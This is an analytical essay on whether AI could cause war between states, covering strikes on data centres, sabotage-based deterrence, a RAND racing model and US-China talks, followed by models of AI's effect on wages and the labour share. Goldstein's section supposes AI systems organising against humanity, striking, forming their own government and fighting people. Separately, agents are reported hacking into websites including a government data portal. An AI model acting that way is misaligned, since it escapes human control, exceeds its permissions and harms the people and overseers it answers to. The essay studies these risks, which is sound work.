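Fearon does see smaller dangers. AI might make a disarming strike look somewhat more promising, and the states it threatened would respond by building more weapons and changing how they operate them. Those responses carry their own risks, and in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Better targeting could also help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent. Fearon gives the example of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He doesn't know whether one side could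 use AI to remove every intruder from its own networks while crippling the enemy's. If it could, its conventional forces would benefit greatly, at least for a while. He worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust.

Fearon's argument is strongest against a war of conquest. Nuclear weapons weaken the lagging state's motive to attack, since it can survive without winning the race, but they do much less to deter a limited attack, such as a raid on data centres. Nobody expects a government to answer a cyberattack or an act of sabotage with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, writes that a nuclear arsenal may discourage a massive strike on a country's AI industry, but that there must be some level of attack below which there is little or no chance of a nuclear reply, and neither side knows in advance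 where that level lies.

### Haste, secrecy and mistaken beliefs

Mueller also argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, perhaps more than on how fast it is actually advancing. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, a government that fears one may attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Specialists in AI and nuclear security at older RAND workshops reached a similar view. They noted that the ability to find every enemy launcher would be so valuable that states may pursue it however difficult it is and however much it alarms their rivals. In all these accounts people make the decision to fight, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also warns.

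Sarah Kreps, who wrote the volume's opening essay, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer, because everyone would know sooner how far each side had got. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it pushes companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

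Each of them points to a different cause of war in Fearon's theory. Clearer information makes it less likely that both sides expect to win, which supports Kreps. But a faster race also shifts power in less time, and in the worked example this turns a peaceful adjustment into an attack. Openness would help at any speed, so a government persuaded by Kreps could seek openness without speeding up. Racing states also have strong reasons to hide their capabilities, so it is doubtful that they would become more open as they sped up.

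Rapid progress would strain the deal in other ways too. States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again and would lose trade and trust if they broke their word. A state that expects to become unchallengeable would lose much less. Governments would also be making decisions about weapons that did not exist when their advisers trained, and a leader who misreads the situation may see a reason for war that isn't there.

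Nobody can say with much confidence whether AI would raise or lower the yearly risk of nuclear war, but it could raise the risk by much more than it could lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.5% a year. If rapid AI progress cut it to a tenth, it would fall by 0.45 percentage points, but if progress multiplied it by ten, it would rise by 4.5 points. If the two outcomes seem equally likely, the expected risk is about 2.5% a year, five times the starting figure.

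Treaties could solve the commitment problem by binding the stronger side, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verified limits on their nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, explain why limits on AI are harder to verify. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can observe. The civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so an inspector would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to confirm that it was complying.

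### Strikes that governments made and strikes they declined

Governments have attacked rivals' weapons programmes to prevent a shift in power. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq, and in 2007 they destroyed one in Syria. Neither country went to war in response. In both cases the main target was a single site, the attacker was much stronger in the air, and the victim had no nuclear weapons.

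States have also held back from attacking a rival's weapons programme. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but Lyndon Johnson's administration decided against it before the first Chinese test in October 1964. Officials had feared what a nuclear-armed China would do, yet less than eight years after the test Richard Nixon visited Beijing. A more frightened president might have ordered the strike, and historians would probably now describe the resulting war as unavoidable.

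Some leaders attack even when their prospects are poor. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because they found the alternative intolerable. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race. A state that is losing the race might also accept heavy damage to its own AI industry if it could do worse damage to the leading state's.

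An AI programme offers many more targets than a reactor. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models and the people who build them, and he includes hacking, sabotage and assassination among the means of attack. Some of these attacks cost very little, and the victim might never learn who was responsible. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already in conflict with the United States and was not trying to stop an AI programme, but the bombing shows that data centres can now be military targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and they base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this expectation.

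But the same abundance of targets makes a lasting success unlikely. In the worked example, a victorious state keeps the prize for good, whereas a strike on data centres destroys machines that the rival can replace. Suppose the strike only postpones the jump in the rival's chance from 0.50 to 0.80. For each year of delay, the attacker keeps a share of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a gain of 0.4. If the attacker's losses from the strike equal 1, three years of delay don't quite make up for them, because the gains, discounted by a factor of 0.9 a year, add up to 0.98. Sabotage that brought smaller losses could make up for them much sooner, so on this calculation covert harassment looks more likely than open war.

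An attacker would also have trouble getting good intelligence. The Israelis could see a reactor from the air, but a rival's progress in AI depends partly on software and on what its researchers know, and Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor precisely. An attacker may start a war over a project that was going to fail, or wait for certainty and act too late. In an abstract on the geopolitical risks of a race to AGI, RAND notes that uncertainty could make the danger feel overwhelming to leaders, or discourage them from taking a great risk over a threat they cannot measure. A paper on international security hosted by the AI company OpenAI also says that technical uncertainty leaves room for incompatible views of the future.

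The sceptics' best argument may be that AI would shift power gradually. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies, armies and governments would need more than a few years to absorb it. Fearon explains why absorbing it would take time. An AI might have brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, and the army must then make thousands of small decisions about training, supply and command, many of which set one part of an organisation against another. If he is right, power would shift over years, and in the worked example the two sides could then adjust peacefully. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans get there first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal.

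This argument is not much weaker if AI arrives much sooner than Mueller expected, as long as armies still absorb it slowly. The exceptions are uses that need few factories, especially cyberattacks, where a new ability could spread across a military in weeks. A government is most likely to expect a sudden loss of security from these uses.

### Goldstein's war between AI and humanity

Fearon's model does not require both sides to be states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies it to humans and AI systems. He thinks people who worry about loss of control leave out a step in their argument. Even if AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, most conflicts do not end in war, because war harms both sides. Anyone who predicts a war must therefore explain why the two sides would fail to make a deal.

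He means AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with humans.

Within that range, Goldstein expects the common causes of war to be unusually strong. Each side would struggle to judge its chances, because AI's abilities are hard to measure, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and nobody has ever fought such a war. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same facts, as in the case from the numerical example where each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning.

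The commitment problem would also be severe, because humanity would be the declining state. AI systems become more capable, sometimes suddenly, as their makers add data and computing power, and they might learn to improve themselves. An AI that agreed to a fair division this year could demand a larger share next year, and people who foresaw this would be tempted to act while they still could.

Goldstein's other cause is that the two sides may struggle to limit violence once a war has begun. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a border, because each side can see that the other has cities and borders too. Schelling called such obvious points of agreement "focal points". AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have little to spare in exchange for the AIs' restraint, and a war that both sides wanted to keep small might become total.

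Goldstein argues that AI systems might be able to fight as one side even though they have no government. They might build one in stages, first going on strike against companies that use them, then setting up shared funds and police forces of their own. They might also fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars, particularly in a weak state or in a country that treated them as slaves.

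The objection is stronger than Goldstein allows. AI systems built by rival companies for rival states may have little in common, and they might ally more easily with groups of people than with one another. Goldstein says his analysis covers many kinds of AI party, from a single agent to a union of different ones, but a two-player bargaining model will be of little use for understanding a conflict in which both sides include people and AI systems.

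Goldstein's argument also requires AI to grow quickly, since that is what makes a deal break down, and to stay near human strength, since otherwise nobody would bargain. But the faster AI improves, the shorter the period in which his model applies. With rapid self-improvement, humanity might have little to fear from AI and then, within a few months, have nothing to offer it in a bargain.

His proposals address these causes. Researchers could measure AI abilities more carefully and design systems that weigh evidence as people do, which would reduce disagreements about who would win. Governments could cap increases in AI ability. They could also give AI systems territory or citizenship, or even found a democratic AI state, so that the systems had something to lose and a peaceful way to press their claims.

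The cap is the most interesting of these options because a declining state normally can't limit its rival's power. Japan could not decide how many ships America built, but people can decide how much computing power an AI system gets. However, a country that capped its own systems while a rival country did not would become the declining state relative to that rival. Better measurement doesn't have this drawback, and it would be useful even if Goldstein is wrong about war. Citizenship looks the least workable, since software that can copy itself overnight could quickly outvote everyone else.

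## What fear of war leads writers to recommend

A government that fears an AI war can threaten its rival, reassure it, make itself harder to hurt, or reach an agreement that both sides can check. Writers on strategy have proposed all of these. They mostly agree that preventive war is a danger, but they disagree about how suddenly AI will shift power and how much one state can learn about another's laboratories.

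### The threat of sabotage

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons why states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and the system could endanger everyone if the rival lost control.

The sabotage would climb a ladder:

- **Espionage:** intelligence agencies read a developer's messages and hack its employees' phones.
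- **Covert sabotage:** insiders tamper with training data, or hackers make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer may not notice.
- **Open cyberattacks:** hackers visibly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- **Physical attacks:** missiles or bombs hit data centres or power stations, a step the three authors think is probably unnecessary.
- **Broader hostilities:** the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

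Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a side that felt protected might act more boldly. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar restraint over data centres. States would agree to leave them unfortified, build them far from cities, and tell one another how they would respond to particular provocations. Inspectors, possibly AI systems that reveal only whether a site is building a dangerous model, would help rivals tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. A state could try to bury its data centres instead, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

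Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training models to refuse harmful requests. It also leaves the strongest systems with a few companies and officials, which affects who holds power at home. For competitiveness, the United States would make more of its own chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off its supply. It would also build drones and write laws for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

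Two of these parts conflict. Security good enough to keep out a rival's spies would also prevent the rival from seeing that a project was harmless, or from sabotaging it quietly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to have the highest level of cybersecurity. There may be a level that stops terrorists but not a foreign intelligence service, but a company would have to deliberately avoid exceeding it.

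The strategy is most persuasive as a criticism of the alternatives. A voluntary moratorium would depend on armies giving up abilities they want, with no way to check on one another. A "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission of the US Congress has recommended, would gather the chips and researchers in one place, where satellites could easily find them. Its advocates have to assume that China would take no action while it was under way.

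### Would the threat work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total disempowerment if only America had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If it does so, he gives another 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. His figures also imply the chances of the other outcomes:

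| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

For every three cases in which the threat works, there are two in which China attacks and America refuses to yield. In some of those, the Americans might carry on in better-defended data centres, but others could end in a major war. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to hit back hard.

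The case for the 70% depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had objected that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. That is possible, but Delaney, like Fearon, thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear weapons.

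The strategy also depends on China noticing a recursion in time to respond. If superintelligence came within days or weeks of the recursion's start, as the critic David Abecassis suggests it could, nobody would have time to respond. If progress took many years, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval at months to years, which is about the range where their strategy could work.

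Even then, the saboteur needs to know when to act. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a company can automate its research gradually without ever appearing to cross a line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian jets near NATO airspace, whose pilots are probably more cautious because nobody has told them exactly when NATO would shoot. In both cases, though, everyone can see the provocation, while automation inside a company is visible mainly to the company and anyone spying on it, so vague limits are more dangerous there.

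Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and agreed steps of escalation. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But a government that has prepared for sabotage and declared it legitimate can act on a false alarm more easily than one that hasn't, so the risk depends heavily on whether the inspections come before the threats.

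The RAND critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses much the same thing whether it stops its project or has it sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 10 and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping a bid for it. Trying is then worth 2 on average, compared with nothing for not trying, so the threat deters only if the state would lose more than 2.5 by failing (0.8 × 2.5 = 2). The money spent on ruined data centres counts towards that loss, so the critics overstate their point. But it may not be enough, and rivals would then have to threaten something beyond the project itself, which moves them towards the top of the ladder, where the risk of a general war is greatest.

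Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM works by pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by the threat of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But if MAIM works this way, the long nuclear peace is not much evidence for it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while both leading AI powers have them. Hendrycks and Khoja also say the standoff need only last some years, until states can check on one another reliably. That makes the strategy easier to defend, but its success then depends on agreements that don't yet exist.

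### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, instead expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. New drugs would still need trials and new weapons would still need factories. No single breakthrough would then give one state mastery over the rest, so rivals would gain little by attacking just before one. The bargaining model likewise allows for peaceful adjustment when power shifts slowly.

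Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would also have the United States watch foreign AI closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind and, above all, become harder to hurt. That includes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres, protecting power grids and preparing the public to cope with disruption. An attacker could then never expect to escape retaliation, and Mazarr regards that expectation as the true source of the nuclear peace.

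Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends leaving data centres exposed so that a rival can stop a dangerous project, while Mazarr recommends protecting them so that no rival is tempted to attack. If power shifts gradually, Mazarr's advice looks better, because exposed data centres invite attacks for little benefit. If recursive self-improvement could give one state a decisive lead within a year, fortifying data centres might look like the first step of a bid for dominance.

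Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and a promise not to attack is least reliable when attacking looks most useful. His best evidence is that neither government seems to expect such a moment. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney's 70% therefore also looks high for the present, though he is estimating what China will believe when AI is much stronger.

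David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also at RAND, propose a strategy meant to depend less on forecasts. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they recommend that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whichever country develops it first and however fast it comes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new military uses of AI as rivals produce them. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The strategy's name recalls the Cold War idea of riding out a nuclear first strike and still being able to respond.

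The strategy still assumes that a state can survive being behind for a while. An anonymous commentary, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that a self-improving AI might pull ahead so fast that no defence could catch up, and then riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Fearon's point about nuclear weapons is a strong answer to this, at least for conquest. The commentary also points out that China might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a breakout rather than as caution. Mazarr's plan has the same problem, and neither strategy can solve it without giving China some way to see what the hardened sites are doing.

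Brian Jackson of RAND thinks resilience could help even a country that loses the race. He argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that using AI will regularly cause accidents, so what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the damage. Suppose the winner gains 10 units of benefit a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents and sabotage, while a rival that starts two years later gains the same but loses only 2. The winner keeps 6 a year and the rival 8, so the rival's total catches up in the eighth year. This assumes that the winner does nothing to hold the rival back, which a government afraid of losing the race would doubt. But a leader who believed Jackson would have less reason to start a war over a two-year gap.

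### When an agreement would hold

Resilience limits the damage from a race without giving anyone a reason to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, examines when two countries would both choose to slow down. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control or a war.

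When the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from rushing. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, it is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 2.4 and when it is above 2.4.

| Shared cost | Own choice | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
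|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal pace | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Normal pace | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5.4 | 3.0 |

If the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had gone slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would fail because each side would gain by breaking it. If the cost is 3, neither side gains by accelerating while the other goes slowly, so an agreement can hold. But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, and both end up with 3.

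Fear of catastrophe therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. With these figures, a country should go slowly only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same (2.4 ÷ 3). If the cost were 6, 40% would be enough. Inspections can raise that confidence, and warnings about the danger lower the confidence each side needs. When the prize for rushing is greater than the cost, even perfect knowledge of the rival's plans would not give a country reason to go slowly.

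Repeated choices can change this. In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. While they wait, each earns C a round from ordinary AI if both go slowly, D if both accelerate and F if it accelerates alone. Suppose they agree to go slowly until one of them cheats, after which both accelerate for good. The agreement then holds if

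p/(1 − p) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

Suppose the shared cost is 1, as in the case that failed before, and C is 1, D is 0.8 and F is 1.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the left side is 2.8 and the right side 0.6, so both countries keep the agreement. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 1.2 and the right side 1.4, so each country does better by cheating. An agreement would be easier to keep while AGI still seemed distant, which is a reason to negotiate early.

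This result holds only if ordinary AI earns more when both countries are careful than when both rush. That could be true if rushed products cause expensive accidents, but companies that are racing now evidently expect to profit from speed. In the model, the shared cost is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a rival's race adds no danger. The authors list this as an assumption that future work could change. If joining added more than 2.4 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival raced, and the race might never start.

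Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to share information and verify promises, since nobody can punish cheating they cannot detect. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would accept limits only if someone could also enforce them, and they see sabotage as the way to do so. Delaney favours research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM. This seems right, since verification would also make the promises Mazarr discusses easier to believe.

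### The American-Chinese talks

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it "AI", but Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than people.

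The next exchange was due by November. Early that month the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi planned to discuss the incident channel at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. The exchange had not yet taken place on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

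The channel could still keep Washington or Beijing from mistaking an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. An investor in the same article asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

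In the RAND model, a channel of this kind would not change the prize for rushing, and each side would learn little from it about how fast the other was going. Sharing test methods might do slightly more, if it led both governments to the same view of the danger. The channel is mainly useful for preventing misunderstanding, but MAIM would make that harder, because a government that practises deniable sabotage would have trouble persuading its rival that a data centre breakdown was an accident.

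## How income could shift from workers to owners

Even if a country avoids a war over AI, most of its people could still lose their income. AI's effect on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, depends mainly on how easily machines can replace workers.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines. If firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and if they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Building more machines lowers the labour share of income when the elasticity is above 1. It raises the share when the elasticity is below 1, because the machines are of little use without workers to run them and employers compete for those workers.

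### A hundred times as much capital

A standard formula gives an idea of how large the effect can be:

Y = (0.4 K^r + 0.6 L^r)^(1/r)

Y is what a country produces in a year, K is its capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is its labour. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 gives 2 and r = −1 gives 0.5. At the start K and L are both 1, output is 1 and workers receive 0.6 of it. K then grows to 100 while L stays at 1. For each unit of labour or capital, workers and owners earn what the last unit adds to output, as they would in a competitive market.

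With r = 0.5, 100 to the power r is 10, so the bracket comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6, and output is 4.6 squared, or about 21. Labour's share is 0.6 out of 4.6, or 13%. But that share of output is 2.76, which is 4.6 times the old wage of 0.6.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage, compared with before | Yearly earnings of one unit of capital (0.40 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 99% | 2.7 times | 0.0001 |
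| 1 | 6.3 | 60% | 6.3 times | 0.025 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 13% | 4.6 times | 0.184 |

The elasticity alone accounts for the difference between 99% and 13%. When it is 2, a unit of capital still earns almost half of what it used to after the stock grows a hundredfold, so the owners' total income rises sharply. When it is 0.5, the extra machines earn almost nothing. Nobody would save enough to build that many machines for so little return, so the first row is a limiting case.

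Wages rise in every row. An elasticity of 2 would make a country far more unequal, but it would not make workers poor.

### AI workers who replace people one for one

For wages to fall, AI has to compete with people directly. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek models this by assuming that AI and robots can do all the work people do. He writes output as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is the level of technology, K is the tools people use, L is human labour and M is the machines. Unlike the tools, the machines add to labour directly and so compete with people.

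As a numerical example, suppose output is Y = K^0.4 (H + A)^0.6, where K is capital, H is the number of people and A is now the number of AI workers. With K and H both 1 and no AI workers, output is 1 and the wage is 0.6. Adding nine AI workers for each person raises output to 10^0.6, or 3.98. But ten workers now share the capital that one person used to have, so each adds less, and the wage falls by 60% to 0.6 × 10^(−0.4) = 0.24. People now earn 6% of output, owners of the AI workers 54% and owners of other capital 40%. This is close to the invented country at the start, where income doubled and wages fell from 60 to 20.

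The 6% figure assumes that AI replaces people one for one. People are one worker in ten, so they get a tenth of the 60% of output that goes to labor. The fall in wages also depends on assuming that other capital doesn't grow. If K also rises to 10, the wage returns to exactly 0.6, although people still earn only 6% of output. If K rises to 100, the wage is 2.5 times what it was before AI.

The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, can collapse without any fall in wages. Writers who treat a falling labour share and falling wages as the same event confuse a forecast of inequality with a forecast of poverty.

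### Capital in the 22nd Century

The best-known recent forecast is about inequality and comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The essay starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until wars or spendthrift heirs reset it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital, so the growth in inequality corrected itself.

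There is good evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour so far. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this to be true at least for the United States. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which makes sense only if labour is the scarcer of the two. And if machines could already multiply without workers, growth should have kept accelerating, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

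They forecast that AI and robotics will remove the need for workers, and that this will end the correction. Capital would then keep earning returns as it accumulated, and its owners' share of income would approach 100%. In the table above, this means moving from the first row to the last and beyond.

The gains would go to a small group. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half's wealth is largely housing, which can't be used to run a robot factory. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and transfers, and above 0.9 for shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

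Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that. People who save more would pull ahead without limit. Large investors would still earn more, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. New founders would no longer displace old fortunes, because AI would start the companies. Poor countries would no longer be able to catch up by bringing foreign machines and know-how to underused workers. They conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital could contain the inequality.

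In a note added in January 2026, they wrote that wages "may even be very high" under full automation, so their essay is weak support for predictions of mass destitution. Those predictions depend on AI workers multiplying faster than the capital they work with, or on something else that makes a person's work worth less in absolute terms.

### How close to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the owners' share of income a good deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. He points out that capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever, and that savers will add to it only while it earns enough. The return must pay them for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, and cover the value that machines lose through wear and obsolescence. Fast progress in AI makes workers easier to replace, but it also makes equipment obsolete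 sooner and therefore more expensive to own.

The formula with elasticity 2 gives an idea of how much this matters. As capital accumulates, a unit's yearly earnings fall from 0.40 towards 0.16 and never go lower. If savers want 5% for waiting, the result depends on how fast capital loses value:

| Value lost each year | Capital stops growing at | Labour share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | falls towards zero |
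| 15% | 36 | 20% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 54% |

Trammell and Patel cite 30% as the yearly loss on the graphics chips that run AI. Real capital earns much less than 0.40 a year to begin with, so the example shows only a pattern, in which a moderate change in the yearly loss rate determines whether workers keep most of their share or lose nearly all of it. Robots that build cheaper robots would have the opposite effect, as Albrecht grants, because replacing worn-out machines would then cost less.

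He also says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. The example with nine AI workers per person suggests otherwise, because people there still earn a wage even though the AI workers are perfect substitutes for them. The wage depends on how much other capital each worker has to use.

Albrecht thinks the transition could plausibly raise the owners' share of income from 30% to 60% or 70%. This would be one of the largest shifts of income to capital ever, so his argument is stronger against the endpoint than against the danger of a large shift. His argument matters most for policy, because he thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as production still needs their labour.

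Some critics reject the essay's scenario altogether. In *AI and the Human Condition*, his Stratechery reply to the essay, technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI would become capable of everything and still obey today's property laws. He considers a loss of control more realistic. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the essay's unstated assumptions that the world goes on supporting humanity at all. Both objections are fair, but the outcomes they raise are worse than the inequality the essay forecasts.

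### Tasks that only people can do

The formulas so far treat labour as a single thing that machines either replace or don't. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo developed a more realistic model, in which production is a list of tasks and automation moves some of them from people to machines. This displaces workers, but it also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether displacement outweighs the other two effects.

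*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends this picture to the point where few tasks are left for workers. The numbers below are invented to illustrate its model. Each worker has nine units of capital, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
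|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation more than quadruples wages at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that limit total output. But as automation spreads, more workers crowd into fewer tasks. When 90% of tasks are automated, the remaining ones no longer lack labour, so some people go back to work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

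More capital delays the collapse in wages. With 99 units per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation is about 30, and it doesn't collapse until automation reaches 99%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages collapse if machines eventually do every task, however much people save, but they can rise forever if a long tail of hard tasks remains. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of a sudden burst of automation followed by a long tail, wages collapse and later recover once capital has caught up.

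Tasks that people still have to do also limit growth. If machines can never do more than half the tasks in the example, output can never exceed 4, however many machines there are. Anyone who expects AI to bring both explosive growth and a stable labour share therefore needs to explain how the two could happen together.

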